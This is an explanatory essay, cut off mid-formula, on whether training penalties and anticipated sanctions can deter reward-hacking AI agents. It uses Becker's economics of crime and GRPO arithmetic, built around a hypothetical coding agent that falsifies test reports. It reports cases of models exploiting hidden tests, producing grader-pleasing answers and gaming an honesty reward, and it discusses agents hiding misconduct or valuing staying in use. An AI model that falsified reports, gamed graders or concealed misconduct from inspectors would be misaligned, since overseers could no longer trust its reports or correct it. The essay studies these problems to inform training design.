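# Can delayed and uncertain penalties deter reward-maximizing AI agents?

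## How a penalty reaches an AI agent

Deterrence prevents misconduct by threatening a penalty. The standard economic model, which goes back to a 1968 paper by Gary Becker, assumes that an offender weighs the gain from an offense against the chance of getting caught and the severity of the punishment. A rational offender stays honest if the expected penalty (the probability of the penalty times its size) exceeds the gain. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies this model to an AI system that gains from a shortcut or a persuasive wrong answer but faces some probability of review, and a penalty if the review goes badly.

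An AI agent is a program, now usually built on a large language model, that works on tasks by taking actions such as editing files, running commands and sending messages. Developers train agents by scoring what they do, and an agent can sometimes score better by cheating than by doing the work. Whether a penalty can prevent this cheating depends first on how it reaches the agent.

A coding agent has to fix a bug and then report whether the program's tests pass. The tests still fail, and the agent can either admit this or falsify the report. A falsified report earns 10 units more than an honest one, and an inspector catches the falsification with probability 0.5. The agent keeps the 10 units even if it is caught, and any penalty is subtracted separately. The baseline makes four assumptions that are generous to deterrence: the inspector catches a falsification immediately if at all, the developer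 can make the penalty as large as it likes, the agent can do nothing to lower the chance of discovery, and the inspector has no interests of their own.

### From scores to behavior

A language model's weights are a very large set of numbers that determine how likely it is to produce each possible next piece of text. An agent's policy is the rule, stored in those weights, by which it chooses its actions. For the coding agent, the policy determines, among other things, how likely the agent is to falsify a report when the tests fail.

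Reinforcement learning changes the policy by trial and scoring. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on one widely used version of the method, describes the loop. The model generates answers to a set of prompts, a second model scores them, and an optimizer adjusts the weights in light of the scores. The score is the reward, and the adjustment is the weight update. In the most common family of algorithms the update has this shape:

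Δθ ∝ Ψ · ∇θ log πθ(a | s)

Here θ stands for the weights, and πθ(a | s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in situation s. The term with ∇ is the direction to move the weights to make that action more likely. Ψ is a single number for how good the outcome was. The update makes the action more likely if Ψ is positive and less likely if it is negative.

Ψ is rarely the raw reward. Training usually subtracts a baseline, for instance the average reward over several attempts at the same task, so an attempt counts as good only if it beats that baseline. Suppose the coding agent makes four attempts and the developer has set the penalty at 30. Two attempts are honest and earn 0. The other two falsify the report. One isn't caught and earns 10, and the other is caught and ends at 10 − 30 = −20. The average is −2.5. Relative to this average, the honest attempts score +2.5 each, the uncaught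 falsification scores +12.5 and the caught one scores −17.5. The update pushes toward falsification with a weight of 12.5 and away from it with a weight of 17.5, so on balance falsification becomes less likely.

Training reinforced the successful lie most strongly of the four attempts, because the optimizer uses only the reward, and an undetected lie earns the same reward as excellent work. The agent did not need to know about the penalty for any of this to happen.

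Reward usually covers a series of actions. *Fitness-Seekers*, an essay from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, defines an episode as the set of actions that share reward with the current action. If one score covers the bug fix, the test run and the report, all three are part of one episode. Lambert writes that language model training normally doesn't discount reward for delay within an answer, so a deduction at the end counts in full against the earlier steps.

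An episode is the span over which training can reward or penalize an agent for the consequences of its actions, and it can be shorter or longer than a transcript. If a developer trains a model to review its own work and confess to cheating, and rewards the confession separately, the confession is its own episode, even if it appears a few lines below the cheating. An episode can also cover many transcripts that contribute to one shared reward. Researchers disagree about where an episode ends in long-running work.

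### Two routes

The deduction of 30 in the example is a training penalty, a reduction in reward that changes the policy through a weight update. It takes effect after the agent has acted, whether or not the agent foresaw it. An anticipated penalty is a future loss that the agent expects and takes into account when it chooses. It can affect the choice without a weight update, and if it deters the agent, nobody has to impose it.

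The language of incentives tends to hide the difference between penalties applied in training and penalties an agent anticipates. Agarwal and colleagues start from Becker's calculating offender, who anticipates penalties, but the penalties they study are training penalties. They state explicitly that "incentivized" means only that the training signal makes a behavior more likely, not that the model consciously reasons about rewards.

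Human punishment relies mainly on anticipation. Legislatures publish penalties in advance, and most people deterred by a fine for tax evasion have never paid one. People also learn from punishment they have suffered, and prison keeps convicts away from new victims. But a court cannot edit an offender's brain to make the offense less likely, which is roughly what a weight update does to an AI agent. Nearly everyone already fears losing money, freedom or reputation, so legislatures can threaten these losses without first having to create the fear. An AI agent may have no comparable fear.

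An AI agent can therefore respond to penalties in training but not to warnings about them, or the reverse. If a model marks difficult tests "skip" purely out of habit, a warning about inspectors won't change its behavior, but a training penalty will still weaken the habit. An agent already in use whose weights no longer change can't learn from deductions from its score. But it may well report honestly if it reads in its instructions that an inspector checks half of all reports and deducts 30 units for a false one, provided that it believes the instructions and its choices depend on the score.

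### Reward hacking and reward-seeking

Reward hacking is getting high reward by means the designers did not intend. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, found recent examples when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in June. In one task, the model included exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a hidden set of tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than for any public model it had run on the same agent software.

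Counting the cheating attempts as successes greatly raised METR's estimate of how long a task, in human working time, the model could complete with a 50% chance of success. The estimate was more than 270 hours, compared with about 11 hours when those attempts counted as failures, though METR considers neither figure robust. An evaluation only measures the model and does not update its weights, so the model showed the kind of behavior that earns reward in training even though no reward was at stake.

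A reward-seeker is an AI that chooses actions according to what it believes will earn reward. The term describes what drives the AI's behavior, whereas reward hacking describes the behavior itself. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* that a model can consistently collect high reward without representing reward. They recall a video game agent whose designers rewarded it for picking up a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level, and which learned to run to the right.

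The same team's blog post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), gives a real example from a version of OpenAI's o3 taken late in a training run that had included no safety training. A user asked the model for a random odd number. Stray data next to the request indicated that a grader, the automated process that scores the output, would reward even numbers. The model reasoned that it should produce an even number and answered 4.

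An agent can hack its reward without being a reward-seeker, and a reward-seeker need not hack. The habitual test-skipper, an example from Højmark and colleagues, hacks its reward without thinking about reward, while a reward-seeker can behave impeccably for as long as it believes that good behavior scores best. Researchers also disagree about which sort of agent training tends to produce. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* sets out the main predictions: that powerful AIs will learn to pursue reward for its own sake, that reward merely "chisels" a collection of context-dependent patterns into them, or that they may end up with almost any long-term goal. All of these would yield behavior that scores well in training, so researchers cannot tell from training scores alone which prediction is correct.

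Deterrence also depends on which reward a reward-seeker is after. An on-episode reward-seeker cares only about reward in the current episode, while a beyond-episode reward-seeker also cares about reward in later episodes or for other copies of itself. If the coding agent is an on-episode reward-seeker, a penalty in next month's episode will not deter it, however certain or large.

### What it means to internalize a sanction

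Economists say that a factory internalizes the cost of its pollution when that cost affects its own decisions, for instance because it has to pay for the damage. An agent internalizes expected future sanctions in the same sense if predicting a penalty when it could falsify the report makes it less likely to do so. The effect must also be stronger when the penalty is more probable or more severe. This requires the agent to connect its present act with the later loss, and the loss must affect something that influences its choices.

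"Expects" and "cares" are shorthand here for a pattern in behavior that one can test for. Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behavior depends causally on its beliefs about what the grader prefers. To apply this definition to sanctions, one could lead one copy of the coding agent to believe that inspectors catch 10% of false reports and another to believe that they catch 90%, keeping everything else the same. If both copies falsify equally often, the prospect of a sanction does not affect their choice. This is true even if neither copy ever falsifies a report, because the agent is then honest whatever the chance of being caught, which is better than being deterred by the penalty.

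In a reward-seeker the two routes overlap, because a training penalty may leave its aims alone and change only its beliefs about what is rewarded in which setting. Højmark and colleagues raise this possibility as a reason why reward-seeking could be hard to train away. The deduction of 30 would then teach the coding agent that inspectors look at test reports, but leave open what it does with other kinds of report. Learning this way also has an advantage, since Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* argues that AIs of this type should adapt to new incentives after very few examples, because they mostly need to revise a belief, and that describing the new rewards in the prompt might even be enough if the AI trusts the description. The essay also predicts that many of them will be too short-sighted to care about getting caught eventually, at least until developers train them to care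 by penalizing them retroactively.

### What can serve as a penalty

Developers, customers and governments can respond to an AI agent's misconduct in several ways. These responses differ in how they affect the agent's policy and in what the agent would have to care about for the prospect of each to deter it.

| Penalty | Direct effect on the policy | Deters in advance if the agent cares about |
|---|---|---|
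| Lower reward | Changes it through the weight update | Reward in the current episode |
| Retraining after discovery | Changes it later, on examples the developer selects | Later reward, or keeping its present policy |
| Loss of access or tasks | None, unless the loss also lowers reward | Finishing the task, or having the tools |
| Withdrawal from use | None; the weights sit idle | Being in use |
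| Deletion | Ends it | Continuing to exist |
| Fine on the developer | None, unless the developer reacts | The developer's money or standing |

Some of these have happened, though the developers concerned did not present them as punishments. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in February the company discarded three days of training on its model Claude Mythos Preview after seeing signs of reward hacking. The model had begun to address notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and was adding more and more disclaimers to exploit a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic went back to a checkpoint from before the model had learned this behavior and changed the training tasks. The rollback removed the version that misbehaved, and training continued from a version that had neither misbehaved in this way nor learned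 anything from the rollback. As a penalty, it could therefore deter only a model that foresaw it and was disposed to avoid it.

Anthropic also built a classifier for its evaluations that detects attempts to break out of a test environment, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human. In an evaluation, this prevents the harm without changing the model's policy. The same interruption in training could reduce the model's reward and so act as a penalty. Anthropic modified the version it uses in training to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade it.

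The effect of threatening to withdraw an agent from use depends on what the agent wants. Redwood Research describes a hypothetical "deployment influence-seeker", an AI that wants to be the one doing the work and would give up current reward to stay in use. Withdrawal would take away what this agent wants, whereas an on-episode reward-seeker would already have its 10 units of reward by the time anyone withdrew it.

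A fine on the developer differs from the other penalties because the agent does not pay it. The fine influences people, who do anticipate penalties, and it affects whether the agent falsifies the test report only if those people respond by changing the reward, the inspections or the model.

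## The arithmetic of expected penalties

Becker treated crime as an ordinary choice under risk. In *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974), a reprint of the 1968 paper, a person commits an offense if its expected utility exceeds what the same time and effort would bring elsewhere. Utility measures how much the person values an outcome. An offender who gains Y and pays a fine f with probability p has an expected utility of

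EU = p · U(Y − f) + (1 − p) · U(Y)

A risk-neutral offender cares only about the average outcome, so losing $100 for certain is as bad as a one-in-ten chance of losing $1,000. For such an offender the formula shrinks to the gain minus p times the fine. With b for the gain and s for the penalty, the offender refrains when

p · s ≥ b

For the coding agent, b is 10 and p is 0.5, so a penalty of 20 makes the expected penalty 10 and leaves the agent indifferent. Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, assume that an indifferent person obeys, but a developer who would rather not rely on that assumption has to set the penalty above 20. If the inspector catches only one falsification in a hundred, the penalty has to exceed 1,000.

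Economists usually base the penalty on the harm, not the gain. *Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1998) gives the standard formula, which Jeremy Bentham had noted in 1789. If an act does harm h and the offender is caught with probability p, the penalty should be s = h/p, because the expected penalty p · (h/p) then equals h. If the harm is $1,000 and the authorities catch one offender in four, the fine should be $4,000. The offender then goes ahead only if the gain exceeds the harm.

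If a falsified test report does a customer harm equivalent to 40 units, this rule gives a penalty of 80 at p = 0.5. That is four times what it takes to deter the agent, which leaves a useful margin for error. Shavell (2003), in *Economic Analysis of Public Law Enforcement and Criminal Law*, points out that a penalty equal to the offender's gain only barely deters, so a small error can make it fail. Someone who stands to gain $1,000 and lose $950 has a reason to act even if the harm is a million dollars. A developer makes the same mistake by estimating the gain from falsification at 10 when it is really 12 and setting the penalty at 21, because the expected penalty is then only 10.5.

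### Trading inspections for severity

Only the product of p and s matters to a risk-neutral offender, but raising p takes more police, courts or inspectors, while raising s takes almost no extra resources. Suppose the coding agent writes 1,000 reports and an inspection always exposes a falsified one. Inspecting 500 reports and deducting 30 for each falsification found gives an expected penalty of 15. Inspecting 10 reports and deducting 1,500 gives the same expected penalty with 490 fewer inspections.

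This calculation gives the developer no reason to stop at 10. Becker measures society's loss from crime as the sum of the net harm from offenses, the cost of catching and convicting offenders, and the loss from punishing them. If p falls and s rises in proportion, risk-neutral offenders commit as many offenses as before and bear the same total punishment, but catching them costs less. The total loss therefore keeps falling as p approaches zero and the penalty rises to match. In Polinsky and Shavell's version, the state moves from a $4,000 fine with a 25% chance of being caught to a $10,000 fine with a 10% chance, and continues until the fine reaches the most an offender can pay. Becker thought this saving might explain why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries combined harsh sentences with a low chance of capture.

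Polinsky and Shavell add that the state should tolerate some offenses even then, because the last offenders it could deter gain nearly as much as they harm others, and catching them costs money. This argument counts an offender's gain as a benefit to society. Stigler (1974, first published 1970), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, doubted that assumption for crimes such as murder, rape and arson. There is even less reason to count the coding agent's 10 units of reward, since they don't make any customer better off, so a developer would stop short of full deterrence only to save on inspections.

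### Reasons to stop short of the extreme

Economists who accept this arithmetic have still found several reasons against very large penalties, including risk aversion. A risk-averse person would pay to avoid a gamble, and a rare, severe penalty is a gamble. In Shavell's example, a 20% chance of losing $1,000 deters such a person more than a 40% chance of losing $500, although both cost $200 on average. This seems to strengthen the case for severity, as Becker concluded, but Polinsky and Shavell count a harm that his main calculation left out. Some people will offend anyway, and exposing them to a huge loss harms them more than the state recovers in fines. When this harm is included, the best fine is generally below the maximum.

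Inspectors also make mistakes. Let ε₁ be the chance that an inspection clears a guilty agent, and ε₂ the chance that it convicts an honest one. Polinsky and Shavell show that the agent offends if

b > (1 − ε₁ − ε₂) · p · s

Both errors weaken deterrence, because clearing the guilty lowers the expected penalty for an offense and convicting the honest lowers the expected reward for honesty. With p = 0.5, a penalty of 30 and both error rates at 10%, the right-hand side is 12 and the coding agent still reports honestly. If the inspector instead wrongly convicts 30% of the honest reports it checks, the right-hand side drops to 9 and the agent gains more by falsifying.

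A larger penalty would restore deterrence, but it would also do more harm to honest agents penalized by mistake. Law-abiding people often far outnumber offenders, so Polinsky and Shavell conclude that sparing them this risk can justify a much lower fine. People who fear a wrongful penalty may also take excessive precautions. A coding agent might similarly hedge every result it reports, including the ones it has checked. Becker notes that a very harsh penalty can also lower p, because judges and juries may refuse to convict.

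An offender's wealth limits how much a fine can take. If the coding agent can lose at most 100 units, the inspector has to catch at least one falsification in ten to deter it, however large the official penalty is. An offender is called judgment-proof when the fine needed to deter it is more than it can lose.

Stigler's objection to extreme penalties applies to offenders who can choose between a small offense and a large one. If a thief loses a hand for taking five dollars, the thief may as well take $5,000. Deterring the larger theft requires an additional penalty for it. Economists call the effect of that additional penalty marginal deterrence.

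Suppose that on one unusually valuable task, falsifying a report earns the coding agent 60 units, and falsifying the report and altering the test logs earns it 65. The inspector catches either offense with probability 0.5, and the penalty is 100 in either case. The agent nets 10 on average from the smaller offense and 15 from the larger, so it alters the logs. If the developer cuts the penalty for the smaller offense to 80, the agent nets 20 from it and leaves the logs alone. Raising the penalty for the larger offense to 120 would also prevent the agent from altering the logs, but only if the agent has 120 to lose.

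The developer could instead look harder for altered logs. That doesn't work if a single inspection checks for everything, as when a tax auditor goes through a whole return. Polinsky and Shavell show that p then has to be high enough to deter the worst offenses, and at that p the minor ones need only modest penalties. Some evidence suggests that graduated penalties have the intended effect on people. In *Marginal Deterrence at Work*, Crinò, Immordino and Piccolo combined data on US inmates with data on state penalties over 50 years and found that steeper penalty scales are associated with less severe crimes.

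A lower penalty can also encourage agents to confess. Polinsky and Shavell propose setting the penalty for offenders who confess slightly below the expected penalty. With a penalty of 30 at p = 0.5, the expected penalty is 15, so the developer could deduct 14 for a confession. This still exceeds the usual gain of 10. An agent that stood to gain 20 would falsify the report, but it would then do better to confess than to wait for the inspector, and the developer would learn of the problem without an inspection.

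### What the arithmetic takes for granted

The rule that an agent refrains when p · s ≥ b depends on six assumptions:

- The agent knows p and s. Offenders act on the odds they perceive. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of a state that raises the probability of enforcement from 10% to 15%. If people take a year to notice, the extra spending may deter few of them in the meantime.
- The penalty matters to the agent. An AI agent may lack the human fear of losing money or freedom, and *Governing AI Agents* (2025) warns against building it in, because an agent that values its freedom has a reason to resist shutdown. *How to Count AIs* (2026) answers the objection that penalties need fear or pain to work. An agent in its sense only has to have goals, meaning that it behaves in complex ways that tend to bring about particular outcomes. A penalty would then have to get in the way of those outcomes.
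- The penalty comes promptly. The formula has no term for delay, and an agent that discounts the future gives less weight to a late penalty.
- The agent has enough to lose.
- The agent can't change p. An agent that can hide its misconduct may put its effort into hiding it.
- The enforcers follow through. In a model from *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025), humans punish a misaligned AI for stealing resources only if the harm from the theft outweighs the cost of the sanction, and the AI steals when it doesn't. Stigler argued that an enforcement agency needs incentives as well as a mandate.

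The baseline for the coding agent assumes the last four. The first two depend on what the agent believes and what motivates it, and the developer can't settle either by announcing a number.

### Certainty and severity among human offenders

If human offenders were risk-neutral, doubling the chance of punishment would deter them as much as doubling the punishment. People with judicial experience have long thought that the chance matters more. Becker showed that, in an expected-utility model, this would imply that offenders prefer risk, at least over the range of punishments they face. If they do, a rare, severe penalty deters them less than a frequent, mild one with the same average, and the case for pushing the chance of punishment toward zero fails.

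Becker supported this with estimates for seven felonies in US states. Nagin, a criminologist who has reviewed the field several times, considers studies of that generation unreliable because they couldn't separate the effect of punishment on crime from the effect of crime on punishment. They also couldn't separate deterrence from the crimes prevented by keeping offenders in prison. But better studies point in a similar direction. In *Deterrence*, Nagin (2013) found that additional police presence consistently deters crime, while lengthening already long prison sentences has at most a modest effect.

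A later chapter, also titled *Deterrence* and also by Nagin, describes the studies behind these conclusions. Several of them test severity by comparing people who face different sentences for the same act:

- Under California's "three strikes" law, a third serious conviction brings at least 25 years in prison. Helland and Tabarrok compared people who had two strikes with similar people who had been tried for a second strike but convicted of something lesser. Arrest rates were about 20% lower in the group facing the long sentence.
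- In Richmond, Virginia, federal prosecutors sought much longer sentences for gun crimes. Raphael and Ludwig found no apparent deterrent effect.
- In Florida, offenders face adult courts from the age of 18. Lee and McCrary looked for a sudden drop in offending at that birthday and found almost none. In a national survey, Hjalmarsson found that young men did expect a higher risk of jail once they came of age, by 5.2 percentage points for car theft, but found no convincing change in the crimes they reported.

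The evidence on policing comes partly from events that changed police numbers for reasons unrelated to crime, and partly from randomized experiments. When German soldiers arrested the entire Danish police force in 1944, robberies rose sharply, while fraud, which visible patrols affect less, rose less. Crime on the National Mall in Washington fell during terror alerts, when police presence reportedly rose by half. In one randomized experiment, police roughly doubled their patrols at randomly chosen high-crime locations, and calls about crime fell by 6% to 13%.

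Nagin limits the claim about certainty to the chance of *apprehension*, because the evidence doesn't show that a higher chance of prison after arrest deters anyone. Arrest may deter partly because friends, family and employers react to it whatever the sentence. Much of the effect also seems to come from police officers whose visible presence prevents offenses. Studies of faster responses to emergency calls, by contrast, found no improvement in catching offenders.

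Severity also matters. In a randomized trial on unpaid court fines, the imminent threat of even a short time in jail strongly encouraged people to pay. Nagin takes this as a sign that the first days of a sentence deter much more than the last years. This is consistent with Polinsky and Shavell's theory, in which the stigma of prison comes with the first year and people discount the later ones. The risk preference that Becker inferred may therefore reflect these features of prison more than a taste for gambling.

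Newer reviews broadly agree with Nagin. Chalfin and McCrary (2017), in *Criminal Deterrence*, found considerable evidence that crime responds to police but far less that it responds to the severity of sanctions. Tyler (2024) ranks certainty first, speed second and severity last. Mears and Stafford (2025), in *Getting Deterrence Right*, are more skeptical of the whole literature. They object that most studies examine only one dimension of punishment, usually certainty. Every punishment also has some severity and some speed, and the effect of each dimension may depend on the others. For instance, harsher penalties might deter little unless the chance of punishment is high.

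By contrast, Friesen (2012), in *Certainty of Punishment versus Severity of Punishment*, found in laboratory experiments that raising the severity of a penalty deterred people more than an equivalent rise in its probability, as Becker's model predicts for risk-averse people. A study of Italian prisoners released with suspended sentences found that a 10% longer suspended sentence was associated with 7.4% fewer convictions. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder that reviewed the study, noted that the prisoners with more time left to serve had also spent less time in overcrowded prisons, which may itself have made them less likely to reoffend.

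The research supports diminishing returns to long prison sentences better than it supports a general law that certainty deters more than severity. Becker's argument requires comparing equal percentage changes in certainty and severity, and few of the field studies do this.

### Is a reward maximizer a better fit?

Several of the human complications have no obvious counterpart in reinforcement learning. *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States* (2026) states the standard objective, which is to find the policy π that maximizes

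J(π) = E[r(τ)]

Here τ is a sequence of actions that the policy produces, r(τ) is its reward, and E is the average over all such sequences. This objective is risk-neutral by construction, so a 50% chance of losing 30 units lowers it as much as a 1% chance of losing 1,500. The first unit of penalty counts as much as the thousandth, and getting caught adds no stigma to the deduction. In theory, Becker's proposal to inspect less often and punish more severely suits this maximizer better than it suits people.

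There is some evidence that simple learning algorithms respond to penalties as the arithmetic predicts. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) describes an experiment with pricing agents trained by Q-learning, a method that keeps a running estimate of how much reward each action brings. After the agents had learned to collude on high prices, the experimenters added a penalty whenever an agent's price exceeded the market average. Collusion fell sharply as the penalty grew and approached zero for large penalties. But this penalty was certain and immediate, so the experiment does not show whether a rare penalty of the same average size would have worked.

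Developers often add a term to a language model's reward objective that keeps the policy close to a starting model. Falsification then declines gradually as the expected penalty rises, instead of stopping at Becker's threshold. The optimal policy multiplies the starting model's odds of falsifying by e^((b − p·s)/λ), where b is the gain from falsifying, p·s is the expected penalty, and λ is the weight of the added term. If the starting model falsifies 20% of its reports, λ is 5, the gain is 10, and the expected penalty is 15, the rate falls to about 8%. If the expected penalty only equals the gain, the rate stays at 20%. No finite penalty reduces it to zero.

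Risk neutrality is also a design choice. *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (2025) replaces the average reward with an objective of the form

(1/β) · log E[e^(βr)]

A positive β gives extra weight to the best outcomes, and a negative β to the worst. The change fits into existing training algorithms with little new code. A positive β could make falsification pay off for the coding agent even when the average penalty outweighs the gain. With p = 0.5 and a penalty of 30, falsification earns either 10 or −20, an average of −5, compared with 0 for honesty. At β = 0.1, however, the gamble is worth about +3.6 under this objective, so training would favor falsification. At β = −0.1 it is worth about −13.6. *RiskPO* (2025) takes a risk-averse approach. Both papers aim to improve reasoning and don't study deterrence, but a developer who adopts such a method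 also changes how large a penalty must be to deter the agent.

These formulas describe what training optimizes, but the resulting agent may weigh risks differently. A reward-seeker that reads about a 1% chance of losing 1,500 units might ignore the threat as too unlikely or go to any length to avoid it, and the training objective guarantees neither response. It may also respond to things that Becker's formula leaves out. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) draws from Becker the prediction that compliance should depend on the size and likelihood of a penalty, not on how the rule is worded. It contrasts this with Gneezy and Rustichini's study of daycare centers, in which a fine for late pickups made parents come late more often because they saw it as a price for permission to be late.

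## Rare, large penalties as a training signal

In Becker's model, a developer can inspect less often and penalize more heavily without weakening deterrence, as long as the expected penalty stays the same. But a training algorithm computes each weight update from the rewards in a batch, a limited set of attempts in which the inspector has either caught or missed each falsification. Larger penalties can therefore make up for rarer inspections in training only if the algorithm preserves this tradeoff when it converts those rewards into an update.

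### The average update

In its plainest form, the policy gradient uses the raw reward as Ψ, the number that weights each attempt in the update. Suppose the coding agent falsifies a report with probability q, and training adjusts the log-odds of falsifying. With a gain b, a penalty s and a chance p of being caught, the average change in the log-odds is proportional to

q(1 − q)(b − p · s)

The average update discourages falsification exactly when the penalty s exceeds b/p, where b is the gain from falsifying and p is the probability of being penalized. This is the same condition as Becker's rule. With b = 10 and p = 0.001, the penalty has to exceed 10,000. A penalty of 15,000 at that probability has the same average effect as a penalty of 30 at p = 0.5.

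### Most batches contain no penalty

The update from any single batch differs from the average update. In a batch of 256 reports, half of them false, with p = 0.001 and a penalty of 15,000, the chance that the inspector catches none of the 128 false reports is 0.999¹²⁸, or 88%. Every false report in such a batch earns 10 and every honest one earns 0, so the update makes falsification more likely. About one batch in eight contains a penalty. If the algorithm subtracts the batch's average reward, a single penalty pushes against falsification almost eleven times as hard as a batch without one pushes for it.

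This favors the developer over thousands of batches but may not over a few dozen, and the agent falsifies more and more in the meantime. The penalty on a false report has a standard deviation (its typical distance from the average) of 15 when p is 0.5 and s is 30, but 474 when p is 0.001 and s is 15,000. Estimating the average penalty as precisely in the second case takes about 1,000 times as many false reports.

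Researchers on self-driving cars have the same trouble with crashes. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles (2022)* describes how nearly all driving data contribute little to the policy gradient, so the gradient estimate has high variance and can mislead learning. One remedy is to make the rare event common in simulation and correct for the changed odds. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling*, estimated the probability of rare events this way with orders of magnitude fewer samples than the methods they compared it with. Their work was on evaluating policies, but a developer could apply the same idea to penalties by inspecting half the reports during training and deducting 30. However, this would give up the saving on inspections that made rare penalties attractive.

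### Conduct that training never sees

The factor q(1 − q) in the average update is zero if the agent never falsifies. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rate or Fate?* that this kind of training cannot create behavior whose initial probability is zero. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) note in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that, in practice, reinforcement learning has no reward signal if a model can't produce even one correct answer.

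The same holds for penalties. If the coding agent never alters a test log during training, training never penalizes it for altering logs, even if the inspector is perfect and the penalty is a million. An agent penalized for false reports might also learn not to alter logs, but that depends on how it generalizes, and a larger penalty for altering logs wouldn't make it more likely.

Very rare misconduct is nearly as hard to correct with rare penalties. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained a model on 400 batches of 256 attempts, or about 100,000 attempts in total. If the coding agent started out falsifying one report in 10,000, a run of that length would contain about ten false reports at the initial rate. With p = 0.001, there is a 99% chance that the inspector would miss them all, in which case training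 would reinforce every one.

Conversely, if an agent always falsifies its reports, training includes no honest report to compare with the penalized ones.

### Dividing by the standard deviation

Many developers train language models with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on a mathematical model, introduced. The model makes G attempts at the same task, and the algorithm scores each attempt against the group:

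Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / std

Here rᵢ is the reward of attempt i, and the mean and standard deviation are taken over the group's rewards. The result, Aᵢ, is the attempt's advantage, which replaces Ψ in the weight update. *Part I* (2025), a study of such training techniques, reports that dividing by the standard deviation helps keep the signal reliable when rewards are sparse. The division also removes the scale of the rewards, so multiplying every reward in the group by 1,000 leaves every advantage unchanged.

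This matters a great deal for large penalties. Suppose that G − 1 attempts earn the same reward r and one attempt earns r − s because of a penalty:

- The group's mean is r − s/G.
- The penalized attempt lies s(G − 1)/G below the mean.
- The standard deviation is s√(G − 1)/G.

Dividing the distance by the standard deviation cancels the penalty s and gives the penalized attempt an advantage of −√(G − 1). In a group of 16, the penalized attempt gets −3.87 and each of the others gets +0.26, whether the developer deducted 1 unit or 15,000.

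GRPO can strengthen penalties as well as weaken them. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, notes that a lopsided group has a small standard deviation, so dividing by it inflates the group's advantages. A small penalty on one attempt in 16 is therefore amplified to an advantage of −3.87, while a huge one is reduced to the same value. The division also boosts a single undetected false report among 15 honest ones, giving it an advantage of +3.87.

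### A group of 16 reports

The following calculation is our own. It applies the GRPO formula to a group in which the coding agent falsifies 8 of its 16 reports.

If the inspector catches none of them, the false reports earn 10 and the honest ones 0. The mean and the standard deviation are both 5, so the false reports get an advantage of +1 and the honest ones get −1, a difference of 2 in favor of cheating.

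Now let the inspector catch k of the 8, with a penalty so large that the original 10 units hardly matter. Each caught report gets −√((16 − k)/k). All the others, honest or false, get +√(k/(16 − k)). Averaged over all 8 false reports, cheating trails honesty by

2√(k/(16 − k))

With one detection, that value is 0.52. Training on a group with one detection therefore discourages cheating only about a quarter as strongly as training on a group with no detections encourages it.

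The number of catches varies from group to group. If each false report has the same independent chance p of being caught, cheating's average lead is

2(1 − p)⁸ − Σ C(8, k) pᵏ (1 − p)⁸⁻ᵏ · 2√(k/(16 − k))

where the sum runs from k = 1 to 8 and C(8, k) is the number of ways to choose which k reports the inspector catches. The lead reaches zero at p ≈ 15.8%. Below that, training makes falsification more likely on average, however severe the penalty. A smaller penalty does worse, since the unlimited one is the best case for deterrence. With p = 10% and a penalty of 1,000, the expected penalty is ten times the gain and Becker's offender would stay honest, but the false reports still lead by about 0.5.

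The threshold depends on how common cheating already is:

| False reports in a group of 16 | Chance of detection needed, with an unlimited penalty |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 35% |
| 4 | 23% |
| 8 | 16% |
| 12 | 14% |

When a group contains only one false report, GRPO gives that report an advantage of +3.87 if the inspector misses it and −3.87 if the inspector catches it, provided the penalty exceeds the gain. The expected advantage is zero at a 50% detection rate, which is the baseline inspector's rate. So GRPO is worst at eliminating misconduct that is already rare. At a 30% detection rate, training reduces frequent falsification but encourages occasional falsification. By the same calculation, with the number of false reports varying at random between groups, the agent would settle at about 15% false reports.

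### Removing the division, and clipping

Liu and colleagues proposed a variant, Dr. GRPO, that subtracts the group's mean but skips the division, which they argued gives too much weight to questions on which nearly all attempts succeed or nearly all fail. Skipping the division restores Becker's threshold for penalties. The advantage is now in units of reward, so a penalty of 15,000 counts 500 times as much as a penalty of 30. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, shows that Dr. GRPO matches another common method, which compares each attempt with the average of the *other* attempts, up to a constant factor of G/(G − 1) that changes only the length of the step.

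The developer then faces the sampling problem again, with an occasional batch that contains one enormous penalty. A standard protection against such batches is gradient clipping, which shrinks any update larger than a set limit. Wong and colleagues used it in their experiments. Suppose clipping shrinks the update from a batch with a penalty to the size of an ordinary update. In the earlier example with p = 0.001, 88% of the updates would push toward falsification and 12% would push equally hard against it. Raising the penalty from 15,000 to 150,000 would change nothing. To reverse the trend, the inspector would have to catch at least one false report in more than half of the batches, which requires a p of about 0.0054 when each batch contains 128 false reports.

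GRPO's objective also includes its own clip, which limits how far one batch can change the probability of an action. Once a penalized action has become, say, 20% less likely, the batch stops lowering its probability. This clip takes effect only when the developer makes several updates from the same batch, and *DeepSeekMath* made one update per batch.

### Adjusting the penalty until violations fall

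Constrained reinforcement learning sets the penalty in a different way. The developer chooses a limit d on the rate of violations and lets the algorithm find the penalty. In the usual form, the policy maximizes

J_R − λ(J_C − d)

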